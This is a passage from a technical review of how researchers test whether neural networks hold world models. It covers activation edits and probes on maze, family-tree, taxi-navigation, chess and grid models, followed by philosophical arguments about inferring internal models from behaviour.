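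- **Causal.** M determines some aspect of the output that varies. Researchers who trained a network to predict the next character of product reviews found a neuron that tracked the writer's sentiment. Fixing it at zero made the generated text negative, and fixing it at one made the text positive.

A world model is causally complete if M determines the entire output. Othello-GPT's world model is probably not causally complete, because the network uses shortcuts late in the game. A local world model meets the conditions only for some inputs, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that researchers will find at most local world models in general-purpose systems. They also allow approximate matches, which they take as evidence that a world model explains part of a network's behavior and that heuristics may explain the rest.

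By design, the definition does not depend on how well the network performs. A lookup table that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe therefore might not contain a world model under this definition, although it would meet Vafa and colleagues' definition of recovery.

The definition also covers only half of what people usually mean by a world model, because it includes whether a network represents the present state but leaves the effects of actions to later work. Most of the Othello edits have the same limit. They show that the network uses its representation of the board to predict legal moves, but not that it can predict the next board. Nanda and colleagues came closer in one experiment, where they found a direction that marks which disks the latest move flipped and subtracted it for one of those disks. The predictions then mostly fitted a board on which that disk had not flipped, with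 0.486 errors compared with 1.686. The network therefore represents at least one effect of the latest move.

### Doors in a maze

In a maze, researchers can edit the connections between places, which determine where each move can lead. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on mazes written as text. Each prompt lists the open connections between neighboring cells in random order, separated by semicolons, and then gives a start and a target. The mazes have no loops, so each has only one right path. The researchers studied two six-layer models, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which have about 19 million parameters each and solved 96.6 and 94.3 percent of the mazes. The models differ mainly in how they encode an item's position in the text.

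In both models, parts of the first layer gather information about the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that follows them. To find out how the models store this information, Spies and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a small number of active features chosen from a large set. Unlike a probe, it learns without labels chosen by the researcher, though the researchers needed labels afterwards to match features to connections. Terry had one feature for each connection, while Stan combined a feature for the specific connection with a general one for semicolons.

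The researchers then switched connections on or off by changing these features, and checked on 200 examples per connection whether the model took the correct path through the altered maze. Adding connections worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection exists than on signs that it doesn't. Extra copies of the information could also explain the difference, since deleting one would leave the others, as in Jiang's example.

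All attempts to remove a connection inside Stan failed, but the prompts in that test listed more connections than its training prompts did, and Stan could not handle prompts of that length even without an edit. Switching on an extra connection inside the network worked in 35 percent of cases, although Stan would have failed if the same connection had been written into the prompt. A behavioral test with longer prompts would have missed this ability and made a failure partly caused by input length look like a gap in Stan's knowledge of mazes.

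These edits are good evidence that the models use an internal list of connections to choose a path. But the prompt states every connection, so the models only have to collect them, whereas Othello-GPT has to work out which disks have flipped. Whether the maze representation counts as "learned" under the 2025 criteria depends on which functions of the text one accepts as simple.

### Swapping people in a family tree

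Language models face a similar task when a prompt describes relationships among people. Qin and colleagues tested how models store this information by combining activations from different prompts, a method they call mosaic experiments. They tested 11 models, ranging from about 600 million to 70 billion parameters.

One prompt said that Alice has a daughter Beth, who has a daughter Carol. Another said that Daisy has a daughter Eve, who has a daughter Fiona. The researchers replaced the activations for the first mention of "Beth" with those for "Eve" and asked about the family. The models behaved as if Eve had taken Beth's place, with Alice as her mother and Carol as her daughter. If the activations for "Eve" had contained the fact "daughter of Daisy", the models should have named Daisy as Eve's mother. The models therefore seem to represent the structure of the family separately from the names.

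In a second experiment, the researchers placed the same name in two different roles and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference should represent the change of role without the name. They then added this difference to one person's activations in a new family and subtracted it from another's, and the model's answers changed as if the two people had swapped roles.

Qin and colleagues next tested whether the models combine relationships while reading or only when a question requires it. Suppose one prompt says that Beth is Alice's daughter, and another says that Beth is Alice's mother. Both then say that Carol is Beth's daughter, so Carol is Alice's granddaughter in the first prompt and her sister in the second. They copied the activations for the statement about Carol from the second prompt into the first. If the models had already computed Carol's relationship to Alice,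 they should have treated her as Alice's sister. They generally treated her as a granddaughter, so they had stored the two links separately and combined them later. In some settings, especially family trees, the answers shifted toward the other prediction, so the models may sometimes do both.

Finally, the researchers inserted false information about a family relationship that changed the model's answer in only one direction. Transformers retrieve earlier information by matching a query against "keys" and reading the associated "values". After the researchers changed a few values, the model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother, which contradicts the first answer. Ordinary text would not normally create this contradiction, but the result shows that the mechanism does not force the two directions to agree.

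These experiments provide stronger causal evidence than a probe would, because the rival accounts made different predictions, before the edit, about how the model would answer. Similar patterns appeared across most settings and models, provided the model could do the task. However, each prompt contained only two links, so the experiments do not show how models would store a whole city.

### Maps that models form and fail to use

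A model can also build an accurate map from its prompt and then make little use of it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned an unrelated word, such as "city" or "wing", to each position on a grid or line. They showed four openly available models long sequences of words produced by moving between neighboring positions. As the sequence grew, the models' activations for words at neighboring positions generally became more similar, and distances between activations came to match distances on the grid.

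When a sequence appeared at the start of the models' own answer, they could usually continue it with a valid neighbor. They often failed when the same sequence was in the user's message, even though only a few formatting markers separated it from the answer. The map in the activations was about equally good in both cases, so a worse map does not explain the failure.

In a harder task, the models saw the sequence followed by up to ten examples of a rule, such as "go two steps down", and had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy was low in most settings and reached about 40 percent on a four-by-four grid. For one-step rules on that grid, guessing among the words that had appeared next to the given one would score 33 percent. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75 percent, so they could often infer the rule once they knew the layout. The map was also less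 accurate in the activations for the examples than in those for the original sequence.

Lepori and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, which reason at length before answering. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models scored almost perfectly when given the coordinates, so their difficulty was in working out the layout or using it. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

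The researchers call the maps largely "inert", meaning that a probe could read them but the model does not use them for the task. This is a causal claim, but the evidence for it comes mainly from behavior and the geometry of the activations, not from editing them. The successful continuations do not show that the models used the map either, because a model could repeat a word that had followed the current one earlier. Moving one word's activations to another position on the grid would test both cases. If the model uses the map, it should then predict the new position's neighbors.

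## Navigation and chess models tested from outside and inside

Researchers have already made this kind of edit to the taxi model trained on random walks. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues concluded that this model was far from recovering the street map, because its compression score was low and the map drawn from its routes was tangled. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues examined the same network's activations and concluded that it contains an accurate map but sometimes fails to track its position on that map. Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

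### Positions, streets and a compass

Beckmann and colleagues represented each intersection by averaging the network's activations over many visits to it and subtracting the average for all intersections. The result is a vector of 1,600 numbers that distinguishes the intersection from the others. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they checked which intersection's average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method was right 99.7 percent of the time, slightly better than a trained linear probe (98.1 percent). For 99.6 percent of intersections, it was right on at least nine visits out of ten.

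The researchers then tested whether changing the taxi's location in the network's activations would change its next move. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one block south of its destination, and intersection T is one block west of that destination. The taxi should go north from X and east from T. The researchers subtracted the vector for X from the activations, added the vector for T, and checked whether the network now chose east. In a trial with 200 such scenes, the network made the right move for T 93 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent without an edit and 8 percent when the researchers used the vectors of random intersections. In a larger trial, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94 percent of the 4,202 intersections they could test.

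A map must include the connections between positions as well as the positions themselves. In one test of these connections, the researchers inserted an intersection's vector, gave the network a legal move, and recorded which other intersection's vector grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 percent of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3 percent. In another test, they trained linear probes to predict where each possible move would lead. The probes were right 89.2 percent of the time at intersections they had not been trained on, even for moves the taxi did not make.

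The evidence for streets is weaker than the evidence for positions. The intersection vectors also encode latitude and longitude, so a probe might sometimes identify the next intersection just by selecting a point a short distance away in the right direction. The insertion test is an intervention, but it gave odd results for two narrower networks that navigate better than this one. The correct intersection was in the top five for only 39.7 percent of streets in one and 17.5 percent in the other. Beckmann and colleagues think the artificial prompt caused this, because it supplies one earlier position where the network normally uses several. They therefore count success on this test as evidence that a network encodes the streets, but don't count failure as evidence against it. That is reasonable for these networks, whose probes did well, but it means the insertion test cannot show that a street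 is missing.

The network also has what the researchers call a goal compass, a pair of directions in its activations that together encode the destination's bearing. When they set the compass to a chosen bearing and let the network make up to 12 legal moves, it traveled within about 18 degrees of that bearing in half of the trials. When they removed the compass, the share of trips that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 percent, but more than 99 percent of the moves were still legal. Knowing the streets and heading for a destination therefore depend on partly separate mechanisms, and a test that only counts completed trips would not show which one had failed.

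Another edit showed that the network could plan shorter routes than it usually did. A single direction in the activations controls how much the taxi wanders. By shifting the activations in the opposite direction, the researchers cut the average length of successful routes from 3.7 times the shortest possible to 1.3 times, although the share of trips that reached the destination fell from 94.7 to 88.6 percent. The network had picked up the wandering from its training data, so its inefficient ordinary routes are weak evidence of how accurately it represents the city.

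### How the network loses its place

The network updates the positions it recorded after recent moves instead of working out its position from the start of the trip at every step. When Beckmann and colleagues erased those records on trips of 27 to 34 moves, the accuracy of the decoded position fell from 99.8 to 14.8 percent. Keeping only the last six positions restored it to 91.7 percent.

The vectors for the 4,516 intersections also overlap. Because 244 dimensions contain 90 percent of their variation, they cannot all be at right angles to one another. This overlap, called superposition, lets the model represent the intersections in fewer dimensions, but whenever one intersection is active, others with similar vectors become partly active too.

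A simple calculation shows when this causes trouble. Let w be the strength of the signal for the true intersection, and let c be the cosine of the angle between its vector and that of a wrong intersection. The wrong one automatically gets a signal of cw, so it overtakes the true one if noise adds more than

w(1 − c).

In the compression test, w was typically a little above 400 at the end of the histories, and the noise was about 50. With w = 430 and c = 0.38, noise would have to add 267, which is unlikely. If w falls to 244, noise only has to add 151, so one of the thousands of other competing intersections is much more likely to win by chance.

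Most such errors do no harm. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors, an arrangement Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. When the network confuses two of these intersections, its next move is usually still legal, and it can then recover its true position from its record of recent ones. The taxi network groups intersections this way but also has vectors that identify individual intersections. The fine-tuning experiments on Othello had suggested that models group states by their legal moves, which looked like a failure to track the state.

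The harmful slips happen mainly on long rides that are still far from the destination. Vafa and colleagues drew their map from trips between random pairs of intersections, a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. Situations where the taxi has made 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go make up only 0.1 percent of those in ordinary rides and 5.4 percent of those on the random trips, but 57.4 percent of the illegal moves occurred in them. The position signal is much weaker in these situations, and the noise grows as the ride gets longer.

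Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal moves by what was happening in the activations just before them. They then removed the noise from the position code and measured how much of the probability of an illegal move disappeared:

| Situation before the illegal move | Share of illegal moves | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection with a fairly similar vector is the most active | 25% | 80% |
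| The right intersection is the most active, but others interfere | 24% | 90% |
| An almost unrelated intersection is the most active | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to give up and stop is also active | 16% | 74% |

In most of the remaining cases, the network gave illegal moves a total probability below 0.001, but random sampling picked one anyway. Edits of the same size in random directions had much less effect. The results are good evidence that a corrupted position code causes most of the illegal moves. However, the researchers used the taxi's true position to decide what counted as noise, so the edits only show what the network could do if it were given a clean signal. They don't show that it could clean up the signal itself.

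This account also helps explain the tangled map. In the new runs, the network reached the destination on 81 percent of random trips and made an illegal move on only 8.5 percent. Its routes could still add many false streets to the map if the network lost its place and kept making moves that fit a different location. Redrawing the map from routes generated with a corrected position code would test this.

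A single forced move did not noticeably weaken the position signal. But the move to which the network assigns the lowest probability almost always leads away from the destination, so many such detours bring the taxi to the same region, far along an improbable route and still a long way from its destination.

The two studies describe the adversarial detour test slightly differently. Vafa and colleagues replaced the network's choice with the legal move it ranked lowest and ensured that a valid route remained. Beckmann and colleagues chose the least likely move that kept the destination within reach, and stopped forcing moves once the taxi had only just enough moves left to reach it. The network completed 51 percent of trips in the old study and 64 percent in the new one. The difference in procedure probably doesn't explain this gap, because the original code gave 63 percent when Beckmann and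 colleagues ran it on 1,000 trips. The original figure's standard error of 5 points implies only about 100 trips, so chance may account for some of the gap.

### Compression failures that remain

Beckmann and colleagues checked whether a low compression score means that the network treats two routes to the same intersection as if they led to different places. In all 146 pairs of histories they examined, the decoded position was correct after both histories, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test. The position signal was almost as strong in the failing pairs as in the passing ones. Errors appeared later, with an illegal move in about 28 percent of the continuations they sampled.

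This is strong evidence against the obvious reading of the score. The network still has not recovered the automaton, but improving how it tracks its position during long rides would do more to repair it than improving how it merges different routes.

As a final test, the researchers strengthened the correct position signal after every move. This helped on all three behavioral tests, but by different amounts:

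| Test | Without the edit | With the edit | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trips with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Trips completed with adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The edit removed about two-thirds of the failures on random trips but only about a third of the compression failures. This may be because the edit only adds a fixed amount to the correct signal at one layer and leaves the noise in place. For several kinds of error, removing the noise had worked better than strengthening the signal.

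The compression test has a sharp cutoff, so it also penalizes small differences in probability that are unrelated to position. The network's input includes the starting point and all earlier moves, which may slightly change the probabilities it assigns to legal moves even when it represents the current position exactly. Strengthening the position signal would not remove these differences.

A comparison with one of the narrower networks suggests that something other than a network losing its place affects the compression score. Both networks were trained on random walks with ordinary next-move prediction. On the random trips, the narrower network's decoded position was wrong after 0.56 percent of moves, compared with 1.52 percent for the original network, and it made fewer illegal moves. If compression mainly measured how often a network loses its place, the narrower network should have scored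 higher, but the two scores were practically identical (0.523 and 0.524).

A pair can also pass despite illegal moves. When the destination was 31 to 45 moves away, about 1.2 moves per thousand were illegal, or roughly three in the 30 continuations sampled for each pair, yet 70 percent of the pairs passed. Either the illegal moves were concentrated in a minority of pairs, or the network often allowed the same illegal move after both histories. In an extreme case, a network that had barely begun training scored 0.404 on compression because it made the same errors after both histories, even though only 1.8 percent of its random trips were free of illegal moves. Sorting the remaining failures by whether the disputed move was legal would show how many come from the map and how many from the threshold.

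### Shortest-path models from the inside

The models trained on efficient routes had done much worse on the behavioral tests, but those tests used random walks, which were unfamiliar to them. Beckmann and colleagues measured each network's position code on the kind of ride it had been trained on. Unfamiliar input therefore can't explain the weak results for these models in the first three columns:

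| Training data | Intersections decoded well | Intersections where moving the taxi usually works | Next intersection read by probe | Error when steering the compass | Random trips with no illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 71.7% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 74.7% |
| Random walks, original network | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 91.5% |
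| Random walks, narrower network | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 17.3° | 96.7% |
| Random walks, narrower network with next-latent prediction | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 17.6° | 97.3% |

The 12.7 percent figure is compatible with the earlier probe accuracy of 0.91 for the shortest-path model because the two studies measured different things. Vafa and colleagues reported how accurately a last-layer probe read the model's position, averaged over all examples. The new figure is the share of intersections where a probe was right on at least 90 percent of visits. If a probe were right 95 percent of the time at half of the intersections and 87 percent at the other half, its average would be 91 percent, but only half of the intersections would meet the 90 percent threshold.

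The decoding method matters even more. Beckmann and colleagues compared activations with the average activation for each intersection, which works well only if position is a main source of variation in the activations. A trained probe can learn to ignore other variation. On the shortest-path model, comparison with averages was right 53.9 percent of the time, while a trained probe was right 92.3 percent of the time, close to the original result. The model's activations therefore contain the position, but less prominently than those of the random-walk models.

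Moving the taxi inside the shortest-path model also worked less often with the probe's directions (20.5 percent of scenes) than with the averages (35.5 percent), even though the probe was the more accurate decoder. Without an edit, the rate was 2.5 percent. Judged by probe accuracy alone, this model would have looked almost as good as the one trained on random walks.

The compass works nearly as well in the shortest-path models as in the others. These models seem to represent which way to head better than where they are, much like the rule follower in the small street grid. This fits the idea that training on purposeful routes leads a model to rely on the general direction of travel. Direction also came before location when the researchers followed a narrower random-walk network through its training. After 1,500 of 300,000 updates, its compass error was already down to 24.6 degrees, but it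 decoded only 8.8 percent of intersections well.

The narrower networks also show that better navigation does not always come from a better map. They make fewer illegal moves than the original random-walk network, although the original does about as well on most of the internal measures. They also trained for longer, on 28 billion tokens counting repeats, compared with fewer than 5 billion for the original. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports that performance had generally not leveled off after a single pass through the data, which is all the original network received. The original may therefore track its location unreliably partly because its training stopped early.

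### Chess models against an adversary

In the taxi study, the activations made a model look better than its behavior had suggested. Chess models gave a less flattering result. Balogh and Jelasity tested their models for soundness. If W(s) is the set of legal moves after history s and m(s) is the move the model picks, a sound model always picks from that set:

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal history s after which at least one legal move exists.

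They chose this goal because a 1967 result by the computer scientist E. Mark Gold implies that no learner can be sure of recovering a set of rules exactly from legal examples alone, but soundness may still be achievable. A single counterexample proves that a model is not sound.

No one can check every possible chess game, so the researchers wrote programs, called adversaries, that look for counterexamples. The adversary plays white and always moves legally. The model plays black, and it loses the test as soon as it picks an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over. The adversaries differ in how they choose among white's legal moves:

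- **Illegal-move search** looks one step ahead and picks the move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.
- **Board confusion** picks the move that causes the largest error in the board that a linear probe decodes from the activations.
- **Adversarial detours** pick the move that the model considers least likely, as in the taxi test.
- **Random play** picks any legal move.
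- **Model play** picks the legal move that the model itself considers most likely.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers with 86 million parameters each, using six sets of chess games and four training methods. Three sets contained random legal games, and the other three contained games played by people or chess engines. On the usual measure, the share of moves that are legal, the models trained on the largest sets scored between 99.75 and 99.98 percent in unfamiliar games.

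The adversaries still found errors in all of them. One model, trained on 10 million random games with ordinary next-move prediction, made legal moves 99.86 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, about 9 percent of 70-move games would contain one, but the illegal-move search made it fail in 97.2 percent of 1,000 games. The errors are therefore concentrated in situations that ordinary play seldom reaches but an opponent can easily find. In about half of these games, the model's error was to declare the game over when it was not, which breaks the rules but is weaker evidence about whether it tracks the pieces' positions.

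The model trained on 16 million games from Lichess, a website where people play chess, seemed much sounder. It made legal moves 99.85 percent of the time, and the strongest adversary beat it in only about 38 percent of games. But all of these games began with ten moves taken from the model's training data. When the researchers began with random legal moves instead, the model failed far more often:

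| Opening | Random play | Adversarial detours | Illegal-move search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from the training data | 10.7% | about 7% | about 38% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 16.5% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 27.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 37.4% | 86.4% |

Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a model trained on sensible games picks sensible moves, which keep the game close to positions like those in its training data and away from positions that would expose gaps in what it learned. The random openings in the comparison are also longer than the familiar ones. Testing familiar openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves would have separated the effect of unfamiliarity from that of length.

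Adversarial detours were a weak test in these experiments. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, they succeeded 51.6 percent of the time, less often than random play (67.3 percent) and far less often than the illegal-move search. Moves to which a model assigns a low probability do not necessarily lead it to respond badly. A model that passes the detour test could still have serious faults, and a more deliberate search might find some in the Othello model that passed it almost perfectly.

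The researchers also tried to teach the rules more directly, in one case by training the model to spread its probability evenly over all legal choices instead of predicting the one made in the game. The Lichess model trained this way had the highest rate of legal moves, 99.98 percent, but even random play made it fail in 91.4 percent of games.

Game length probably explains much of that contrast. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many of the models suddenly became unreliable beyond that point. Models trained on all the legal moves usually lasted longer than the others, so more of their games reached the limit. In the researchers' breakdown of errors, illegal moves account for only 15 of the 91 percentage points and wrongly declared endings for 2. Much of the rest probably comes from games that ran past 150 moves. A player who knew the rules would still know them at move 151,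 so the failure is genuine, but it shows a dependence on game length more than a poor grasp of how the pieces move.

### Whether the network uses the decoded board

The chess models' activations contained much information about the board. For the model trained on 10 million random games, a linear probe identified the contents of 95.5 percent of squares. When Balogh and Jelasity trained the probe together with the model, the probe's accuracy rose to almost 100 percent, but the model was no sounder. The illegal-move search still succeeded in 97.6 percent of games.

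Results from the board-confusion adversary support the same conclusion. It made the decoded board less accurate, but against this model it provoked fewer failures than random play, 54.1 percent compared with 67.3 percent. The illegal moves it provoked were seldom due to a misread board, since only 14.4 percent of them would have been legal on the board that the probe decoded. For the Lichess model trained together with its probe, the share was 2.3 percent. These models usually made illegal moves while the correct board, or something close to it, was readable in their activations.

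The researchers also calculated the direction in which the activations would have to change to improve the predicted move, and the direction that would improve the decoded board. These two directions were almost at right angles in every model. The researchers conclude that the boards their probes decode have little or no causal role in most of the models.

The evidence for this conclusion has an important gap because the probes read only the last layer. By then a network has done nearly all of its computation, and any remaining representation of the board may be a by-product. In the random-walk taxi model, researchers read the position best at layer 18 of 48 and changed it best at layer 11. The edits that changed Othello-GPT's moves also began in the middle layers. A chess model could use its board representation in the middle layers to work out the legal moves, and leave a copy in the last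 layer that has no effect on its output. Training a probe together with the model might even cause the model to keep a copy of the board that only the probe uses.

We would also expect two unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions to be nearly perpendicular, so the near-right angles are not evidence that the board is unused elsewhere. An almost perfect probe leaves very little error to correct, so the direction of the remaining correction may not mean much.

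In about a quarter of the taxi model's illegal moves, the correct intersection was the most active one, but weaker signals from other intersections pushed the network toward the error. A decoder that reports only the most likely position would have missed these signals. Similarly, a chess probe could pick the right piece for a square while traces of other boards affect the next move. The network would then be using an imperfect board representation.

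Models trained on less data, 500,000 games, are a partial exception. Of the illegal moves that board confusion provoked in these models, 26 to 58 percent were legal on the decoded board, so misread boards could explain many of their errors. A direct test would be to edit the model's internal representation of the board at each layer, as researchers did with Othello-GPT, and check whether its moves become legal for the new board.

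### Exploring and planning on small grids

The taxi and chess models each learned one fixed set of rules. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, instead trained transformers to work out a new map from each prompt. Every map was a four-by-four grid, but the 16 places had new two-letter names each time, so a model could not memorize which place was next to which. The researchers compared three models with 124 million parameters:

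- The **exploring model** learned to predict the next step in random walks of 120 steps.
- The **planning model** read a walk that visited every place exactly once, and then had to produce the shortest path between two places.
- The **mixed model** began as the planning model and received further training on the same task, but with random walks of 10 to 50 steps in the prompt.

The exploring model handled changes well. On an unfamiliar five-by-five grid, 98.3 percent of its next steps were correct. Its accuracy was perfect after two or three steps of a walk, fell to 71 percent after about 11, and rose above 96 percent again after more than 30. At first the model strongly favored going back the way it had come, which is always legal. This tendency faded as the walk became longer, which suggests that the model replaced a rule of thumb with a map once it had seen enough of the grid. A test that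 used only very short walks would have given the rule of thumb a perfect score.

The planning model was also perfect at its own task, but it failed completely when the walk in the prompt had a different length. On a five-by-five grid, it found only 3.6 percent of the shortest paths from one edge to the opposite edge. The mixed model found 78 percent of the same paths, but its accuracy fell to 28.6 percent when the start and goal were farther apart than any pair on the training grid.

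Linear probes could read a place's coordinates from the exploring model's activations by layer 8 of 12, with an R² of 0.93. In its last layers, places with the same available moves had similar activations, as in the taxi model. The planning model had no such clear layout. It represented places in the top half of the grid almost identically to their mirror images in the bottom half, a shortcut that probably reflects the symmetry of its training walks.

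Baumgartner and colleagues then tested at which layer the models stop depending on the past directions. They set the activations for all the earlier direction words to zero at the input to one layer and checked whether the model could still do its task. The exploring model had to complete a loop of four to 12 steps by naming the place where it started. It failed almost every time when the directions were erased in an early layer, but succeeded every time when they were erased at layer 8 or later, because by then it had moved the information it needed somewhere else. In the planning and mixed models, accuracy recovered only gradually from layer to layer, so they depended on the directions until much later layers.

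The researchers conclude that exploration produced a map and goal-directed training produced strategies that depend on the path. This matches the difference between the taxi models, but other differences between the models could also explain the result. The exploring model completed loops while the others searched for shortest paths, which may require using the directions for longer. The models also differed in prompt length and number of passes through the data, and the planning models were never trained to predict the walk itself. The erasure test shows that the exploring model no longer needs the direction words after layer 8, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the coordinates the probe reads. Swapping the coordinates of two places would test that.

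Extra training on random walks greatly improved the mixed model's behavior and gave its activations a more grid-like layout, but the model depended on the direction words in the same way as before. A researcher who saw only the better scores might have concluded that it had switched to using a map.

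## What each kind of test can and cannot establish

Researchers who disagree about whether a network has a world model may be making different claims. At least four are in play:

- *Behavior.* In the situations tested, the system acts as if it had a world model.
- *Content.* Its activations contain a structure that matches the environment.
- *Use.* That structure guides what the system does.
- *Reliable use.* The structure guides the system correctly whenever the task requires it, including in unfamiliar situations.

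The taxi model trained on random walks contains a map and uses it, but not reliably, because it sometimes loses track of its location. The chess models' last-layer activations encode most of the board, but there is little evidence that the models use this information.

For each test, the next table lists the claim a good result supports, the rival explanation it counts against, and the rival explanation it leaves open.

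| Test | Claim | Counts against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-move test | Behavior in ordinary situations | Random guessing, if most moves are illegal | Memorized sequences and rules of thumb |
| Compression and distinction | Behavior across different histories | Rules that depend on the route taken instead of the state | A very large memory |
| Detour test | Behavior away from the usual path | Memorized routes | A good rule of thumb for each position |
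| Revaluation test | Behavior after a change | Cached values | Habits learned from many similar changes |
| Inductive bias probe | Behavior on new tasks | Skills tied to the original task | Learning from the new examples alone |
| Search by an adversary | Reliable use, if other tests have shown use | Faults that random tests miss | Faults that this adversary cannot find |
| Activation probe with controls | Content | Chance, or a probe that computes the answer itself | Information that the network ignores |
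| Intervention with random edits as controls | Use | Information that the network ignores | A pathway that the network does not normally use |

### From success to a world model

The argument from good behavior to a world model has two premises:

1. The system responded correctly in every situation that the researchers tried.
2. Only a system with a world model could do that.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block attacked a similar argument about intelligence. He imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite. When a judge types a sentence, a machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The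 machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

A table listing the legal next moves after every possible taxi history would pass the compression and distinction tests in the same way. Under a structural definition of a world model, the table is therefore a counterexample to the second premise.

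Block considers the objection that no such table could exist. He estimates that an hour's conversation might consist of 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the target is a definition of intelligence. That answer is much weaker when the question is how an actual network works.

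The random-walk taxi model has 1.5 billion parameters. Even if every intersection in Manhattan had only two exits, there would be about 5 × 10¹⁵ routes of 40 moves, or more than three million for each parameter, so the model cannot have stored them all separately. But a table with one entry for each pair of intersection and destination would have only about 21 million entries, which might fit. To use that table, the model would have to infer its current intersection from its past moves, which is a large part of having a world model.

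Rules of thumb take little memory, so the size argument does not rule them out. Block also suggests that a smaller table combined with a "bag of tricks" might do as well as most people in a conversation. To rule out such a mixture, researchers need tests on which the tricks fail.

A second reply is to choose the tests after training. Block's machine would still pass, because it stores an answer to every question, but a system that can store only a tiny share of the answers will probably be asked a question it has not stored. If a system failed in 1 percent of situations, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 independent tests drawn at random. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, at least for situations drawn in the same way. It is weak evidence of how the system would perform in situations that an adversary might seek out,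 as the chess models showed.

The argument from size already relies on more than behavior, because the number of parameters is a fact about the system's internals. Block makes a similar point about a proposal to define intelligence as sensible behavior achieved without an exponentially growing search. The definition includes a condition on internal processing, so anyone who accepts it also accepts that behavior is not enough. Outsiders can't make the calculation above with any precision for a commercial model of unknown size.

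Other philosophers think that the linguistic behavior of Block's machine, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence (*Behaviorism and psychologism*). The equivalent test for a route table is to look for a question it gets wrong. For example, if a street closes after the table is finished, the table will give bad directions unless its makers also listed the right moves for every possible closure. Covering each added type of change makes the table much larger, so tests that combine several changes are harder to pass by memory alone.

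The theorem by Richens and colleagues avoids this dispute, because its conclusion also holds for a lookup table.

### From failure to no world model

The argument from bad behavior also has two premises:

1. A system with an accurate world model would pass this test.
2. The system failed it.

Failing a test does not establish that a system lacks an accurate world model, because a system with an accurate model may still fail. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to apply that knowledge. For example, a native speaker who knows the grammar may still lose track of a long sentence because of limited memory.

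Developmental psychologists have found ways to distinguish a lack of knowledge from an inability to act on it. Babies drop their favorite toys without apparent concern that they will fall. They may do this because they know nothing about gravity, or only because they have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed infants objects that either rested on a surface or seemed to float, the infants looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

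A fairer test can also confirm a lack of competence. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that might be only because they lack the vocal tract for it. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone considers it safer after this experiment to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language, because signing removed the most obvious obstacle.

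*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models. The distinction also fits the taxi model, whose internal map was better than its compression score suggested.

One practical reply to this defense is that an accurate map doesn't help if the network can't use it when needed. A passenger whose taxi tries to turn into a street that doesn't exist gains nothing from the accurate map inside the network. This is a good reason not to rely on such a system, and under a behavioral definition of a world model, it is enough to conclude that the system lacks one. But engineers still need to know whether the map is wrong or the network has failed to track its position on it, because the two faults need different repairs.

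The other reply is that hidden competence is too easy to claim, because if every failure can be blamed on an unspecified obstacle, no result could count against a world model. Someone who appeals to hidden competence should therefore name the obstacle and show that performance improves when researchers remove it without supplying the missing knowledge. The experiment with floating objects meets this standard, since it required no manual skill and did not teach the infants that objects fall.

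Many tests of networks only partly meet this requirement. Sixteen worked examples greatly improved GPT-4's addition in base 9, but examples can teach a method as well as clarify a question. Strengthening the taxi model's position signal reduced its errors, but the researchers had to supply the taxi's true position.

### From decodable to represented

A probe can support a further argument:

1. A simple probe can read some structure, such as a street map, from a network's activations.
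2. If a network's activations match a structure, the network represents that structure.

Probe controls help establish that the match is real. The second premise is harder to defend, because matches are easy to find. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that a match can help determine what something represents only if it is used.

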